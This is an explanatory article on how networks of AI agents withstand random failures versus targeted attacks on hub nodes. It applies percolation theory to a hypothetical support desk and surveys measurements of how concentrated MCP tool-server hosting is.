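# Random failure versus targeted attack in large deployments of interacting AI agents

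## What do random failure and targeted attack mean for a network of AI agents?

In a random failure, a network loses parts by chance, regardless of their position. A targeted attack removes parts because of their position, usually starting with the best-connected ones. The distinction comes from network science, which studies systems as points joined by links. It matters there because a network in which a few points hold most of the links usually survives random losses but breaks when it loses those few points.

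Engineers now build networks of AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and take actions, often through other software. Many of these networks depend heavily on a few parts, so the result from network science seems likely to apply to them. But that depends on what counts as a part, a link and a failure, none of which is obvious for AI agents.

### A support desk run by agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses customer service as an example of work that a firm might divide among agents, with separate agents for sorting requests, technical troubleshooting and escalations. As an imaginary example with simple numbers, suppose a company runs 100 worker agents, of which 40 sort requests, 40 troubleshoot, and 20 handle complaints and refunds. Another agent, the orchestrator, splits each request into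 tasks, assigns the tasks to workers and combines their results.

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up an order or pay a refund, an agent needs a tool server, a service that offers agents data or actions. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources, which the AI developer Anthropic launched in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a call works. The application that contains the agent opens a separate connection to each tool server and asks for a list of its tools. The language model picks a tool and fills in the details, the application sends the call, and the server runs the function and returns the result. For instance, a request to summarise the latest support tickets would go to a server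 connected to the company's ticket database.

The imaginary company uses three tool servers. All 101 agents use the ticket server, the 40 troubleshooters also use a server that holds the product manuals, and the 20 refund workers use one that can make payments. The company runs the manuals and payments servers on its own machines. The maker of the ticketing software hosts the ticket server. This saves the company some set-up, but Guo and colleagues point out that hosted servers leave control of the running code with the host.

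The company found all three in a registry, a catalogue from which agents or their operators find and install tools. The MCP project opened an official registry in September 2025. According to the launch announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), each server's maintainers supply its description, other organisations can build public or private catalogues on top of the official one, and the registry's maintainers can remove entries that contain malicious code or impersonate a legitimate service.

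That leaves the language model, which in this example, as in many deployments, runs on a model provider's computers. Every agent sends a request there each time it needs to choose its next step.

### Three graphs of one deployment

A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them. A node's degree is the number of links it has. If links have a direction, in-degree counts the incoming links and out-degree counts the outgoing ones. A hub is a node with far more links than the network's average node, so if 20 agents all talk to one another, none is a hub even though each has degree 19.

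The support desk yields at least three different graphs, depending on what a link stands for.

In the message graph, a link joins two agents that send each other messages. The orchestrator has 100 links and each worker has one. The average degree is just under 2, so the orchestrator is a hub. Reid and colleagues call this layout hub-and-spoke.

In the dependency graph, an arrow runs from each agent to each service it needs to do its work. The orchestrator looks ordinary in this graph because it has the same two outgoing arrows as a worker that sorts requests, one to the model provider and one to the ticket server. Those two services are the hubs.

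The placement graph links each program to the machine it runs on. The company runs 103 programs of its own (101 agents and two tool servers) on five machines.

| Node | Links in the message graph | Incoming links in the dependency graph | Links in the placement graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| A worker | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model provider | absent | 101 | runs elsewhere |
| Ticket server | absent | 101 | runs elsewhere |
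| Manuals server | absent | 40 | 1 |
| Payments server | absent | 20 | 1 |
| One of the five machines | absent | absent | 20 or 21 |

No node is a hub in more than one column. An engineer who drew only the message graph would find the orchestrator, perhaps add a spare, and miss the model provider. The registry fits none of the columns well, because the company needs it only when somebody installs or updates a tool. The support desk keeps working if the registry goes offline for a day, but a malicious entry installed from it can cause harm weeks later.

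One node in the dependency graph can also be many programs in the placement graph. The July 2026 version of MCP makes this easier because each request now carries everything a server needs to handle it, so any copy of the server can answer (release announcement, Model Context Protocol, 2026). The ticketing company could run ten copies of its server on ten machines, and losing one would have little effect. But all ten copies would still share the same code and any bugs in it. Different products can share code too. Guo and colleagues found that tool servers written in Java overwhelmingly build on the same framework, Spring.

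All three graphs appear at a larger size in a real deployment. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped. The lead was instructed to divide the work and the helpers to bring it their questions, so the lead was the intended hub of the message graph. It may have been less critical than 999 links would suggest, since the agents also used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The hub of the dependency graph was a gateway, the only way out of each agent's sealed environment, through which the agents reached the language model, the database and the shared file store.

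The placement graph is where the trouble came. When the agents shared a single machine, it reached its limits at about 100 of them, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. For the large run, each agent got a virtual machine of its own. That removed a hub from the placement graph and did nothing about the gateway. (Virtual machines run on physical ones and often share them, so a placement graph that ends at the virtual machines can still hide a hub underneath.)

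### Stopping, erring and changing sides

A node can fail in three ways, and the classic mathematics of networks deals mainly with the simplest, in which the node stops. It crashes, runs out of memory or loses its connection, and its links are lost too. If a worker stops, the orchestrator gets no reply and can give the task to another worker. If the orchestrator stops, 100 healthy workers sit idle. Both failures are fairly easy to notice because an expected message does not arrive.

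A node can also keep running but give wrong output, which for an agent includes taking wrong actions. Reid and colleagues list several reasons why agents built on language models are prone to this. Their abilities are surprisingly uneven. For example, an agent might summarise the market trends in a financial report perfectly but be unable to read the graphs. Small changes in the wording of a request can change the result. Early instructions can drop out of a long exchange. The model also samples its output at random, so the same input can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and an engineer who repeats a failed request may see nothing wrong.

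An agent's position also affects how much harm its errors do. When a sorting worker mislabels a refund request as a technical fault, one customer waits longer. When the orchestrator splits requests badly, every worker may do good work on the wrong task, and the workers will have trouble catching the mistake because they generally cannot see the whole task. Reid and colleagues add that agents typically accept a flawed result from another agent without checking it, so one early error can grow as it passes down a chain. The strength of this tendency needs to be measured in a given team, and is much less certain than the fact that a crashed orchestrator assigns no work.

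A compromised node keeps running but acts for an attacker. A compromised worker can handle nearly every ticket correctly and misbehave only on the few that the attacker cares about, which makes it much harder to spot than a worker that simply performs badly. A node that stops takes its links out of the network, while a compromised orchestrator keeps all 100 of its links and can send false instructions down any of them. Researchers in distributed computing plan for the worst case by assuming a Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way, including sending different falsehoods to different agents.

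The most important node therefore depends on the kind of failure. In-degree is a decent guide to how widely an outage spreads but a poor guide to how much an attacker can take. The payments server, for example, has an in-degree of 20, the lowest of the company's services. An outage there delays some refunds, but the company loses money if an attacker controls the server, even though 81 agents never use it.

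### How the failing node is selected

"Random" and "targeted" describe how the failing nodes are selected, not whether the failure is accidental or malicious. A loss is random if a node's position in the network played no part in its selection, whatever caused the loss.

Accidents can strike hubs. The orchestrator runs on ordinary hardware and software, and it will eventually crash. Attackers often can't choose which agent they reach. Someone who hides instructions in a support request reaches whichever sorting worker opens it, and that worker has a degree of one. The attack is deliberate, but the node it hits in the graph is close to random.

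With 101 agents, a single random loss hits the orchestrator with probability 1/101, or about 1%. A targeted attacker who can reach the orchestrator hits it every time. To compare the damage, count the workers that can no longer deliver finished work: one if a worker stops, 100 if the orchestrator does. The expected damage of one random loss is then

(100/101) × 1 + (1/101) × 100 ≈ 1.98 workers,

against 100 for the targeted loss, a gap of about fifty times. The two terms in the sum are equal. Half of the expected damage from random failure comes from the one case in a hundred in which chance picks the hub, so a company that has watched twenty workers crash without consequence has learned very little about the other half.

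The 1% also applies to only one loss. If the company loses one randomly chosen agent a day and repairs it overnight, the chance that the orchestrator has gone down at least once passes 50% on day 70.

The 1% figure covers only the message graph. Excluding the registry, the whole deployment has 110 nodes: 101 agents, three tool servers, the model provider and five machines. The orchestrator, the machine it runs on, the ticket server and the model provider can each halt the entire desk, so a uniform random draw hits one of these four 3.6% of the time. The increase from 1% shows how much a single graph can leave out, but 3.6% is not a forecast, because real components fail at different rates.

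Unequal failure rates also blur the line between random failure and targeted attack. The shared machine in Martin's account failed because so many agents ran on it, even though no one attacked it. Where load gathers at hubs, accidents tend to hit them more often than they would if failures were purely random. Attacks also tend to hit whatever is exposed to the outside, such as the workers that read customers' messages. Purely random and perfectly targeted losses are best treated as reference cases, with most real incidents somewhere between them.

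### Why scale matters

The gap between the damage from random failure and from targeted attack widens as a team grows. In a team with one orchestrator and *n* workers, a random loss disables just under two workers on average, however large *n* becomes, while the loss of the orchestrator disables all *n*. *Agent Swarm*, a product of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, puts up to 300 agents under one orchestrator. At that size, a single random loss has about a 0.3% chance of hitting the orchestrator. Larger teams also lose members more often, so their operators get used to small, harmless failures. Such teams are still the exception, but the use of agents is growing quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up AI agents,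 up from 27% a year before. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its system for managing them. Most of these agents will never exchange a message, so they do not form one network in the message graph. They are much more closely connected in the dependency graph, because agents at companies that have never dealt with each other can call the same model provider.

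## Why does a network with hubs survive random losses and break under targeted ones?

In the support desk, every message passes through one orchestrator, so losing it stops the work. Large networks usually have many hubs, so the effect of losing nodes is harder to predict. Network scientists worked out this effect around 2000, first by simulation and then with algebra simple enough to do by hand.

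### The experiment of 2000

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, or an average of four links per node. In the exponential network, every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, so most nodes had close to four. The scale-free network grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This rule, called preferential attachment, produces a power law, in which the share of nodes with *k* links is proportional to a power of *k* (here *k*⁻³). Most nodes have only a few links, but a handful have a great many. In 130-node illustrations of the two types, the five best-connected nodes linked directly to 27% of the exponential network and more than 60% of the scale-free one.

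The experimenters simulated failures by removing nodes at random, and an attack by removing the node with the most links, then the next, and so on. Callaway, Newman and colleagues (2000) report in *Network robustness and fragility* that the links were recounted after each removal, though they think this makes little difference to the overall behaviour. As they removed nodes, the experimenters measured the size of the largest connected cluster and the "diameter", by which they meant the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes.

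The scale-free network's diameter did not change when 5% of its nodes failed at random, but it doubled when the best-connected 5% were removed. The exponential network's diameter rose slowly, and by about the same amount under random failure and targeted attack. Random failures made the scale-free network shrink slowly as single nodes dropped off, while a targeted attack on 18% of its nodes broke it into many small pieces.

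Albert and colleagues repeated the test on maps of two real networks, the Internet and the Web. Each node in the Internet map was an autonomous system, which is a whole network run by one operator, such as an Internet provider. Each node in the Web map was a page.

| Network | Nodes | Share removed when an attack breaks it up |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential model | 10,000 | 28% |
| Scale-free model | 10,000 | 18% |
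| Web (a sample of pages) | 325,729 | 6.7% |
| Internet (autonomous systems) | 6,209 | 3% |

Randomly removing 2.5% of the Internet's nodes had no visible effect on its diameter, while removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The paper notes that 2.5% is far above the 0.33% failure rate of Internet routers. The comparison is loose because the nodes are autonomous systems, each of which can contain many routers.

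### When does a network hold together?

The algebra concerns the giant component, the connected part of a network that contains a sizeable share of its nodes. Someone exploring a network by following its links uses up one of a node's links by arriving there. If the nodes reached this way have more than one other link on average, the number of places to go next keeps growing, and the exploration can cover a sizeable share of the network. If they have fewer than one, it soon runs out. Gross and Barth (2022) explain the condition for a giant component along these lines in *Network Robustness Revisited*.

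The average that matters here isn't the ordinary mean degree. A node with 100 links sits at the end of 100 links, so somebody following a random link is 50 times as likely to arrive there as at a node with two. Weighting every node by its degree gives the average degree of a node reached along a random link, which is kappa:

kappa = E[k²] / E[k]

One link served for the arrival, which leaves kappa − 1 links to follow. A giant component therefore exists when kappa − 1 is greater than 1, or

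kappa > 2.

Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived this condition in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), then learned that Molloy and Reed had derived it by a different method in 1995. It is usually named after Molloy and Reed.

The condition assumes that the links are random apart from the degrees. It can fail badly when they are arranged some other way, and Gross and Barth note that it is easy to build a network with 100 onward links per node and no giant component. Suppose 100 companies each run a copy of the support desk, with one orchestrator and 100 workers, and no agent messages another company. Kappa in the combined message graph is 50.5, far above 2, yet no connected part contains more than 1% of the agents, because every hub is linked only to workers that have no other links.

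### Why random removal has to go so far

Suppose a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the nodes fails. Each onward link now leads to a working node with probability 1 − *f*, so the average number of usable onward links drops from kappa − 1 to (1 − *f*)(kappa − 1). The giant component disappears when that number reaches 1, which happens at

f = 1 − 1/(kappa − 1).

This is the percolation threshold for random failure, also from Cohen and colleagues. A few hubs can make kappa very large because the degrees enter it squared, and a large kappa puts the threshold close to 100%. The network then has so many onward links that random failures would have to destroy nearly all of them to break it apart.

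For a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, kappa keeps growing as the network grows, so the threshold approaches 100%. Cohen and colleagues took the Internet's exponent to be about 2.5 and its size to be over a million nodes, and concluded that more than 99% of the nodes would have to fail at random before the giant component collapsed. That figure depends on enormous hubs. With an exponent of 3.5, which makes large hubs much rarer, their threshold falls to about 50%. Callaway and colleagues kept the exponent at 2.5 but made degrees much above 100 very unlikely, and got a threshold of 83%.

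The formula also shows that a network without hubs withstands random losses well, although the original experiment can suggest otherwise. In an exponential network, kappa is the mean degree plus one, so with a mean degree of 4 the random-failure threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Albert and colleagues give 28% and describe this network as responding in much the same way to failures and attacks. The 28% makes sense only as a threshold for attack. (For an attacker who removes nodes in order of their original degree, the same theory gives about 36%, and recounting the links after each removal should lower that.) Hubs raise the already high threshold for random failure and make the threshold for attack much lower.

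### What happens when the hubs go

An attack on the hubs does two kinds of damage at once, which Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2001), in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, calculate separately. The nodes with the largest degrees disappear, so kappa falls steeply. The remaining nodes also lose every link that led to a hub, and there are many such links because hubs have so many ends. If the degrees follow a power law with exponent α greater than 2, removing the best-connected fraction *p* of a very large network cuts each remaining link with probability

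p^((α − 2)/(α − 1)).

With α = 2.5 the power is one third, so if an attack removes the 1% of nodes with the most links, the other 99% lose about 22% of their links. They would lose 1% if the removed nodes were chosen at random.

For an exponent of 2.7, Callaway and colleagues found that removing the 1% of nodes with the most links was enough to destroy the giant component. They add that the network can be seen as fragile, because 1% is a very small share of its nodes, or as fairly sturdy, because it holds together until an attacker has found and disabled every node with more than ten links. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters more depends on whether the attacker's difficulty lies in the number of targets or in reaching particular ones.

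### A worked example

Take 10,000 nodes joined at random, of which 9,900 have two links each and 100 are hubs with 100 links each.

The degrees add up to 9,900 × 2 + 100 × 100 = 29,800. The squared degrees add up to 9,900 × 4 + 100 × 10,000 = 1,039,600. So kappa = 1,039,600 / 29,800 ≈ 34.9, and the threshold for random failure is

f = 1 − 1/33.9 ≈ 97%.

Removing the 100 hubs, which are 1% of the nodes, destroys the giant component. Each remaining node had two links, and if all of them had kept both, kappa would be exactly 2, the borderline. But the hubs held 10,000 of the 29,800 link ends, so each of those links had a 33.6% chance of leading to a hub and being lost. A node reached through a surviving link now has an average of 0.66 onward links instead of one, which lowers kappa to 1.66.

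This can be checked without the formula. A node with two links can only be part of a chain, so the intact network amounts to 100 hubs with 5,000 connections between them. About a third of these connections are direct links, and the rest run through one or more two-link nodes. Removing the hubs leaves roughly 3,300 loose chains, with three nodes each on average and about 20 in the longest.

The threshold marks where the giant component ends, but says nothing about its size before that. Callaway and colleagues give equations for the size. Let *u* be the probability that a link does not lead to the giant component. That happens if the node at its end has failed, or if the node works but none of its onward links leads there either. In this example a link leads to a two-link node (one onward link) 66.4% of the time and to a hub (99 onward links) 33.6% of the time, so after random removal of a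 fraction *f*

u = f + (1 − f)(0.664u + 0.336u⁹⁹).

With half the nodes gone, *u* is about 0.749 and the last term is practically zero. A surviving two-link node is cut off if neither of its links reaches the giant component, which has probability *u*² ≈ 0.56. Surviving hubs are almost never cut off. Since two-link nodes make up 99% of the survivors, the giant component contains about 45% of the nodes that still work (1 − 0.99 × 0.56). The same method gives the other rows below.

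| Nodes removed | Nodes still working | Share of working nodes in the giant component |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 9,900 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 at random | 9,000 | 94% |
| 5,000 at random | 5,000 | 45% |
| 9,000 at random | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50 hubs | 9,950 | 75% |
| 90 hubs | 9,910 | 19% |
| All 100 hubs | 9,900 | None exists |

The top and bottom rows both describe the loss of 100 nodes.

The rows for 50 and 90 hubs show how missing some hubs weakens an attack. A chain is cut off only if the hubs at both of its ends are removed, so removing half the hubs cuts off about a quarter of the chains. An attacker who misses ten hubs leaves nearly a fifth of the network connected. Missing a single hub can matter more in real networks, because their hubs differ in size. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* describes simulated attacks on an Internet model of 6,470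 nodes. An attack that missed the biggest hub, which had 1,458 links, was drastically less efficient.

Removing nodes in order of degree isn't always the most effective attack. Finding the smallest set of nodes that breaks up a network is NP-hard, so no known method of solving it stays fast as networks grow. Even with only 50 nodes, an exhaustive search would have to test about 10¹⁵ combinations (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025, *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*). In practice, attackers and defenders both rely on shortcuts. Ranking nodes by degree is the simplest, and a defender who tests only that one may miss a better attack.

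### What "survives" leaves out

The example network survives random failure until 97% of its nodes are gone, according to the threshold formula, but it would be useless for most purposes long before that. After 50% random loss, more than half of the working nodes can no longer reach the giant component, and after 90% the component contains fewer than 80 of the original 10,000 nodes. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the component as becoming "diluted".

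Researchers choose how much loss counts as failure. Artime and colleagues list studies that declared a network broken when its largest component had shrunk to 80%, 18%, 10% or 1% of the original size. Under random loss, the example network reaches the 80% threshold after about 12% of its nodes have failed and the 1% threshold after about 89%, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its threshold. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes an alternative that needs no threshold, which is to add up the size of the largest component over the whole course of the removal.

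The robustness also depends on having many hubs. If half of the support desk's agents fail at random, there is an even chance that the orchestrator is among them, and then no two surviving workers can reach each other. In the 10,000-node example, the same rate of loss leaves about 50 hubs working, enough to keep much of the network connected. Kappa in the support desk's message graph is 50.5, which would put its random-failure threshold at 98%. But that calculation describes large networks in which hubs can substitute for one another, so it is no reassurance for a team with a single orchestrator.

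Even a node inside the giant component may be poorly served, because paths can become very long before the network breaks. The theory treats connection to the rest of the network as what a system needs to work, which Artime and colleagues call a "bare-bones requirement". In a well-connected random network, the typical distance between two nodes grows with the logarithm of the network's size, but Cohen and colleagues (2001) found that near the threshold it grows with the square root of the component's size. For a component of 10,000 nodes, that means on the order of 100 steps instead of a handful. A data packet may only be delayed by such a long path, but a task that passes through 100 agents could go wrong at any of them.

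The model also assumes that when one node is lost, the others keep working. It therefore excludes cascades, in which the remaining nodes take on extra load and fail in turn, and coupled networks, in which a failure in one network disables parts of another.

One way to estimate how well a damaged network still provides service is to measure how much traffic it can carry. *Characterizing the Robustness of Complex Networks* (2008) does this for 18 artificial networks from six models, under random removal and two kinds of attack. The networks that kept their throughput best had short paths and fairly equal degrees, and the paper recommends placing any extra hubs at the edge of the network rather than in the middle.

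### Unequal degrees are enough

Neither threshold requires a power law, although people often state the result as a property of scale-free networks. The effect depends on a small share of the nodes holding a large share of the links. The worked example shows it with only two degrees, 2 and 100.

This makes a long dispute about how common scale-free networks are much less important. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 data sets on social, biological, technological and other networks. For a data set to meet their strictest definition, nearly every version of the network extracted from it had to follow a power law that was statistically plausible, had an exponent between 2 and 3, covered at least 50 nodes and fitted no worse than the alternatives. Only 4% qualified. Under a looser version of the same tests, 10% qualified, and 49% showed no evidence of scale-free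 structure by any definition. In 88% of the data sets, a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve) fitted at least as well as a power law.

Defenders of scale-free networks replied that this was the wrong test. *Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) explains their view that "scale-free" describes what a network would approach if it kept growing forever by the same mechanism, so a finite sample can fail a statistical test without showing that the network isn't scale-free. This reply is weak where the growth mechanism is unknown, as it is for many networks, because the extrapolation depends on it. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) partly avoids the problem by comparing smaller samples drawn from each network. Many networks changed with sample size as a power law cut short by a network's finite size should. The paper also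 cites a study by Voitalov and others, who allowed departures from the power law among nodes with few links and judged scale-free networks "definitely not rare".

Estimates of the exponent are sensitive to how the power law is fitted. This matters because, in the theory, kappa grows without limit when the exponent is below 3, and the resistance to random failure grows with it, as does the ease with which an infection spreads. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, examined 3,440 lists of degrees from Broido and Clauset's collection. Fitting a power law requires choosing the degree at which the tail begins, and often many nodes have exactly that degree. In 9.9% of the lists, changing only how many of these tied nodes went into the fit moved the estimated exponent across 3. In a network of physicists who had coauthored papers, changing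 the range of starting points allowed for the tail moved the exponent from about 4 to about 7.

Someone who runs a particular network can set most of this aside, because a finite network has a finite kappa, which they can calculate from a list of its degrees without fitting a curve. A log-normal distribution can produce the same behaviour as a power law. For example, if the median degree is 3 and the logarithm of the degree has a standard deviation of 1.5, kappa is about 88 and the random-failure threshold is about 99%. Holme reports that he already worked on the principle that a heavy tail matters far more than whether a power law fits it, and he believes most of his colleagues did too. In networks of agents such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the useful measurement is likewise how unequal the degrees are, not which curve they follow.

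### Are the best-connected nodes the critical ones?

A more damaging objection is to the assumption that nodes are linked at random once their degrees are fixed. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) argue in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet* that this assumption is false for the Internet's routers, and that without it there is no reason to think the Internet's hubs are the weakness they were supposed to be.

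They argue from the limits of hardware. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. Long-distance cables are also expensive, which gives operators a reason to combine traffic from many users before sending it far. These constraints put the routers with many links at the edge of the network, where they collect traffic from homes and offices, and the fast routers with few links in the middle. Abilene, an American academic network whose operators published its full layout, had this structure. Its backbone was a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities, and any router with a very large number of links was in the local networks.

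Doyle and colleagues compared the performance of several small networks that had exactly the same list of degrees but different arrangements of links. In SFnet, the best-connected routers formed the core. HOTnet had a core modelled on Abilene's, with the best-connected routers at the edge. Given the same realistic limits on each router, HOTnet could carry 576 gigabits per second and SFnet about 5, because SFnet's hubs became bottlenecks. They then deleted routers one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss did the most harm, until about 20% were gone. SFnet was fragile when it lost its hubs, as the theory predicts. In HOTnet the most harmful losses were core routers with few links, and it still performed well without them. After heavy damage, HOTnet carried more traffic than SFnet did when intact.

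The two networks have the same degrees, so they have the same kappa, and the formulas above give them the same thresholds. The formulas average over all the ways of randomly joining nodes with those degrees. Networks like HOTnet are so rare among these that they would almost never arise by chance, though an engineer would build one on purpose. Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019), in *Lessons from “A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet’s router-level topology”*, describe the usual reasoning as a logical error. Preferential attachment creates both a power law and critical hubs, but a power law can arise in other ways, so finding one is no evidence that the hubs are critical. They recall that network engineers found this obvious, and complain that network scientists still commonly believe the Internet has critical hubs.

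The objection is convincing for routers, though HOTnet is a simplified network designed to make the point. The objection doesn't overturn Albert and colleagues' measurements, because their Internet map showed autonomous systems, not routers. *Redundancy and Robustness of the AS-level Internet topology and its models* confirms that the graph of autonomous systems is "extremely fragile under node attack". But deleting one node from that graph represents losing all of one operator's equipment at once, which is far harder to cause than the loss of a router.

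People design agent deployments too, so degree alone doesn't show which agents are critical. The support desk's orchestrator has the most links and is also the core, much like a hub in SFnet. But if one of the sorting workers exchanged messages with 1,000 customers' own agents, it would have ten times the orchestrator's degree, and its loss would inconvenience only those customers until another worker took over. An engineer has to remove each node, in a model or in a test, and measure how much work still gets done to tell these cases apart.

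All of these calculations deal with nodes that stop working. Doyle and colleagues say that the Internet's protocols are designed to route traffic around components that disappear, whether by accident or attack. They say the Internet's real fragility is to components that "fail on", or keep running and do harm, as when a worm or a flood of malicious traffic uses the same mechanisms that normally keep the network working.

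## Do real agent ecosystems have hubs?

Every layer that researchers have measured has hubs, a few nodes with far more links than the average node. How much depends on these hubs is less certain. Estimates of the largest company's share of remote tool servers range from 22% to 86%, mostly because researchers found the servers in different ways.

These measurements all use public data. They show where tool servers run, which code the servers share, how often people install them, and which agents comment on each other's posts on an open website. None of them shows how one company's orchestrators and workers depend on each other.

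### Where the tool servers run

A tool server can run on the user's computer or on a remote machine that agents reach over the internet. When many remote servers share a host, one failure there can disable them all. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to measure how common this sharing is. The sample had 150 server addresses from Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts servers, and 29 from the official MCP registry. The Smithery addresses came in equal numbers from the top, middle and bottom of its usage ranking. Only 76 of the 179 addresses accepted a connection within five seconds.

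Sohail then looked up which network each of the 76 belonged to. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, had 65. Google, Amazon and one other network had three each, and Microsoft and a sixth network had one each.

To turn this into a single number, Sohail used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

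HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is 1 if one host has everything, and 1/*n* if *n* hosts have equal shares. Here it is

(65² + 3 × 3² + 2 × 1²) / 76² = 4,254 / 5,776 ≈ 0.736,

about what a market of 1.4 equal hosts would give. Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated, a threshold from American antitrust policy.

Multiplying the index by the number of servers gives kappa for the hosts, 76 × 0.736 ≈ 56. This is the average number of servers on the network of a randomly chosen server. If that server goes down because its whole network has failed, on average about 55 of the other 75 go down too.

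The trouble is that 56 of the 76 servers came from Smithery, and all 56 share one internet domain. Sohail acknowledges that taking 150 addresses from one registry and 29 from the other inflates Smithery's share of the sample, but still calculates the index from the two combined. The 20 servers from the official registry give a different result. If all 56 Smithery servers sit behind Cloudflare, which is likely given the shared domain, then nine of the other 20 do too. The index for those 20 is

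(9² + 3 × 3² + 2 × 1²) / 20² = 110 / 400 ≈ 0.28.

Even 0.28 is a little high, because a small sample pushes the index up. The index is the chance that two random draws land on the same host, and with only 20 servers, one pair of draws in 20 picks the same server twice. The chance that two different servers share a host is 24%. Finding nine of the 20 servers on Cloudflare is also compatible with a true Cloudflare share of about 26% to 66%.

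For comparison with ordinary websites, *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) covers about 1.4 million address records, the entries that connect a website's name to a machine. Cloudflare had 40.0% of them and Amazon 16.9%, which gives an index of about 0.19. Tool servers in the official registry therefore show little sign of being more concentrated than the web in general. The figure of 0.736 mainly reflects the choice of network by one platform, Smithery. That choice still matters to a company that gets all its tools from Smithery. Such a company also depends on a second hub, the central authorisation server where clients must log in before they can use any server Smithery hosts. A failure there could block access to all of those servers even while Cloudflare is working.

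Sohail also describes the 29 official addresses as the registry's complete list of remote servers, but dates the data to June 2025, three months before the registry opened. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers there in August 2026. Whatever the correct date, 20 servers are weak evidence about a registry of that size. A map of hosts also goes out of date. In Kraishan's census, 4.2% of the servers with more than one version had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry.

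*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a much better sample. To find out how many servers supported the July 2026 version of MCP, it drew 1,000 addresses at random from the 31,326 eligible remote addresses in the official registry. The sample covered 685 domains, grouped by the last two parts of the host name, and 110 entries were on one shared platform. Even the most unequal split that fits those numbers has a concentration index below 0.06. But this measures concentration by domain, and hundreds of unrelated domains can use the same network, so Cloudflare could still have a large share.

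Wang and colleagues contacted the same 1,000 addresses in October and again in November, and some of the changes were concentrated at a single host or domain. The number of unreachable addresses rose from 40 to 119, and 47 of the new failures were at one host. Of the 27 addresses that went from showing only the old version of the protocol to supporting both, 16 were under one domain. Anyone who treated the addresses as 1,000 independent servers would have badly misjudged both changes.

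*MCP Servers on the Internet* reports a survey by Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines. In late April 2026, Censys found 12,520 services that responded as MCP servers, spread across 425 networks. Amazon was the largest host, with 22.4%. The eight networks that Censys lists, which don't include Cloudflare, give an index of about 0.06.

The method probably explains much of this. Most of the services Censys found (61.5%) answered at a bare numerical address. A server behind Cloudflare usually answers only someone who knows its name, which a registry supplies and a scan may not. A scan also picks up many things that nobody depends on. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers through search engines for internet-connected devices. In a random sample of those that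 required no login, most were tests or demonstrations. Of 1,118 servers prepared for closer study, the researchers removed 387 as redundant, for example because several were copies of one deployment.

| Sample | Size | Share of the largest host | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohail, both registries | 76 servers | 86% | 0.74 |
| Sohail, official registry only | 20 servers | 45% | 0.28 |
| Websites in *Detecting Bot Detection* | 1.4 million records | 40% | 0.19 |
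| Censys scan | 12,520 services | 22% | about 0.06 |
| Wang and colleagues, by domain | 1,000 entries | at least 11% | below 0.06 |

A sample with a low index can still have hubs. The average network in the Censys scan has about 30 services, while Amazon has 2,801, or 95 times as many. Cloudflare has only five times the average in Sohail's sample. Amazon is the more extreme hub by this measure, but losing it would remove 22% of the services in the scan, whereas losing Cloudflare would remove 86% of those in Sohail's sample. Even the Censys scan, the least concentrated sample, shows the classic contrast between random and targeted loss. Losing one of its 425 networks at random would remove an average of 0.24% of the services, about a hundredth of what losing Amazon would remove.

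Like the maps of autonomous systems, these figures treat a company's whole network as one node, and losing all of it is much less likely than losing one data centre.

### The code they share

Tool servers on different hosts can still fail together if they run the same code. The finding by Guo and colleagues about Java servers and the Spring framework is one example. In 2025, the team collected 16,950 server listings from six registries and discarded more than half as empty, abandoned or copied. Of the remaining 8,060, 55.0% used JavaScript and 38.3% used Python.

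Guo and colleagues call this a monoculture, but a programming language is a poor candidate for a hub. Two JavaScript servers may share no libraries, and a bug in a library affects only the servers that use it. The Spring example also involves few servers, because only 126 (1.6%) were written in Java. The stronger candidates are libraries for the two main languages, such as axios and requests, which send web requests, or zod and pydantic, which check that incoming data has the right form.

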